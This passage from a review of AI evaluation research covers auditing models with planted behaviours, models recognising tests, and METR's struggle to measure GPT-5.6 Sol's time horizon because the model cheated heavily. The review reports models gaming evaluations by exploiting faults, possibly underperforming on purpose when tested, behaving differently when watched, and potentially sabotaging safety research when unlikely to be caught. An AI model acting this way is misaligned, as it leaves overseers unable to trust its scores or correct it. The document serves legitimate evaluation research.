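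Labels are less certain for spontaneous lies, which evaluators most want to detect, than for instructed ones. Luikham used the instructions to label instructed lies, but had to rely on another language model to identify spontaneous ones. In a check of 120 responses, that model's judgements matched a human's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

### Harder planted cases

Researchers can also vary how they plant a behaviour and test whether a method still works. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an automated investigator's success rate, averaged across its tools, was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read a model's internals raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest type would conclude that they help.

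Some models with a planted behaviour might be easier to audit than others because they show it more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, largely removed this difference by adjusting the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. The quirks were harmless, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up. They planted each quirk in seven ways, one of which altered the data in a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding a narrow stage at the end. They also trained other models to imitate the ones with planted quirks.

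The researchers then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An investigator who read these descriptions identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, 16.3% in the imitators, and 10.8% in models with the quirk built into normal training. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for the training method.

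Defenders of planted cases can reply that these results show how to build better ones. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, which removed most of the trace. With as much unrelated text as original data, their investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant naming only the general subject. Mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in some models. But when Szablewski and colleagues made eight similar comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

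Wang and colleagues suggest moving a planted model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(planted).

At q = 1, the model keeps all of the planted training, and at q = 0 it reverts to the original. A researcher can lower q until the model's conversation and reasoning look normal, as long as it still shows the behaviour reliably.

If a method finds the same behaviour however researchers plant it, its success is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one training recipe. But planted behaviour that is harder to detect is not necessarily more like behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. The success rate on natural cases could fall outside the range researchers have measured, and Szablewski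 and colleagues expect quirks acquired earlier in training to be harder to detect than any of theirs.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, and it may then act differently. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, includes both the recognition and the change in behaviour in its definition of evaluation awareness. Here the term covers only the recognition, as shown in a model's words or internals, because this makes it possible to ask separately whether recognition affects a score.

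The usual measure of test recognition is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, gives a rate of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models.

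*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the rate in a simulated AI company. The model worked there as a research assistant and had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

| Model | Mentions a test, without written reasoning | Mentions a test, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
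| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Sonnet 4.5's rate was roughly twice as high here as in the earlier audits, so the rate depends on the scenarios as well as the model. It can also depend on how evaluators count. The program running AISI's simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did so after the model had mentioned a test. An evaluator who looked only at the final version of each conversation would miss those remarks. Figures from different evaluators therefore do not form a single trend.

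A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Claude Mythos behaved as if it were aware of a test but left no trace of this in its written reasoning. Souly and colleagues showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation, or gave it one interaction and then asked whether that had been an evaluation. These questions measure whether the model can tell tests from real use, but not whether it was thinking about tests before anyone asked.

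### Whether recognition changes a score

Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 85% of the others. Recognising the test may have improved its behaviour, or the more artificial scenarios may have both looked like tests and offered less temptation to misbehave. In the second case, the model would have behaved just as well without recognising the test.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to change the model's recognition of tests while keeping the tasks the same. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes such an experiment. Researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes testing from conversation, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often. Random changes to its activity had much smaller effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

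This is good evidence that something connected with recognition was improving the model's behaviour, but suppressing the signal may have changed more than recognition. *Propensities Please* acknowledges a similar problem with its method, which compares a model before and after training on invented documents. The training may change how inclined the model is to misbehave as well as what it believes about oversight.

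Anthropic's experiment concerned misbehaviour, so its result cannot simply be applied to capability scores. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. It might instead try harder, which would help an evaluator who wants to see its best performance. To test the effect directly, an evaluator could give the model the same problems with and without signs of a test, then mark both sets of answers against the same reliable key. If recognition differed between the two conditions but scores did not, awareness could be common without affecting that measurement.

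The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. If recognition lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points and occurs in 20% of runs, the overall score will be 2 points too low. Counting only the runs in which the model mentions a test could underestimate the error.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also distort a score by breaking the rules to pass a task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for this tried it at least some of the time. Asking models whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

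In June 2026, METR (2026) reported an attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those runs:

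| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating runs can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%. Leaving them out gives 3 out of 6, or 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or above 16 hours, respectively.

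What the evaluator wants to know is how often the model would have succeeded if it had worked within the rules every time. Let s be the share of all runs that it solved honestly, c the share in which it cheated, and q the unknown proportion of those cheating runs that it could have solved honestly. The rate she wants is

s + c × q.

In the example, this is 0.3 + 0.4 × q. Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Leaving out the cheating runs sets q to 0.5, the model's success rate in its honest runs. That would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat more on tasks it finds difficult. For several of METR's most informative long tasks, excluding the cheating runs left no data. This helps explain an interval from less than two working days to more than five working years.

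None of the three figures is a good estimate of the capability. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful because it describes how well the model did within the rules in this set-up. It would understate what the model could do if the model cheated on some tasks it could have solved, and overstate it if METR missed some cheating. The figure of over 270 hours has no clear meaning as a task length, because how long a person needs to do the work properly has little to do with how hard it is to find a shortcut.

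How evaluators count cheating also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR does not consider any of the figures robust, but it concluded from OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. Evaluators could get a better estimate of q by removing the faults that made cheating possible and rerunning the same tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might leave fewer runs in dispute.

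### Measurements that affect what they measure

Gasser and co-authors (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology) that measurements of AI models are "not external to the objects being measured", because the same companies, incentives and competition shape both the models and the tests. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. They think an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because developers train models to do well on tests.

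The article overstates how directly models adapt to evaluations when it describes them as adapting during a test. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and most of the adaptation happens when developers train the next version, so evaluators have some opportunity to change the tests between versions. The broader argument does not depend on how quickly models adapt, and it explains why scores that match real performance at one time may not match it later.

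One response is to use private or newly written tasks, which a model cannot have memorised. Gasser and co-authors agree that this is necessary but consider it a temporary fix, because developers will adapt to each new benchmark. A model may also recognise a new task as a test just as easily as an old one. Gasser and co-authors propose that independent reviewers regularly check whether a benchmark still tracks what it was designed to measure, and that it be retired unless it passes.

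Records of ordinary use avoid this problem because there is no test to recognise. But users choose the tasks, so a dangerous ability may never come up, and often nobody knows the right answer. Such records are also scarce. Gasser and co-authors cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

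Souly and colleagues combined the two sources. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, then had a language model summarise the tasks and ran them again in a simulation. This gave them three of four possible combinations:

| | Real use | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Records of staff using Claude Code | The same tasks, run again |
| Task with an opportunity for sabotage | No data | AISI's sabotage scenarios |

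Comparing the two sets of ordinary tasks isolates the effect of the simulated environment, because the tasks are the same. Even the best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better at telling real records from the sabotage scenarios, so mainly the tasks, rather than the simulated environment, looked like tests.

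This check is limited because all the real records came from one organisation's use of Sonnet 4.5. It also tests whether models can tell the two settings apart, but a model could behave differently in them without being able to say which is which. An evaluator could also compare how often a model completes the same ordinary tasks in both settings. A large difference would show that the test conditions were changing the score, even if the model never mentioned a test.

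The empty cell is harder to fill, because checking simulated results against real use would mean giving the model a real opportunity to damage safety research. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their simulated scenarios, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught.
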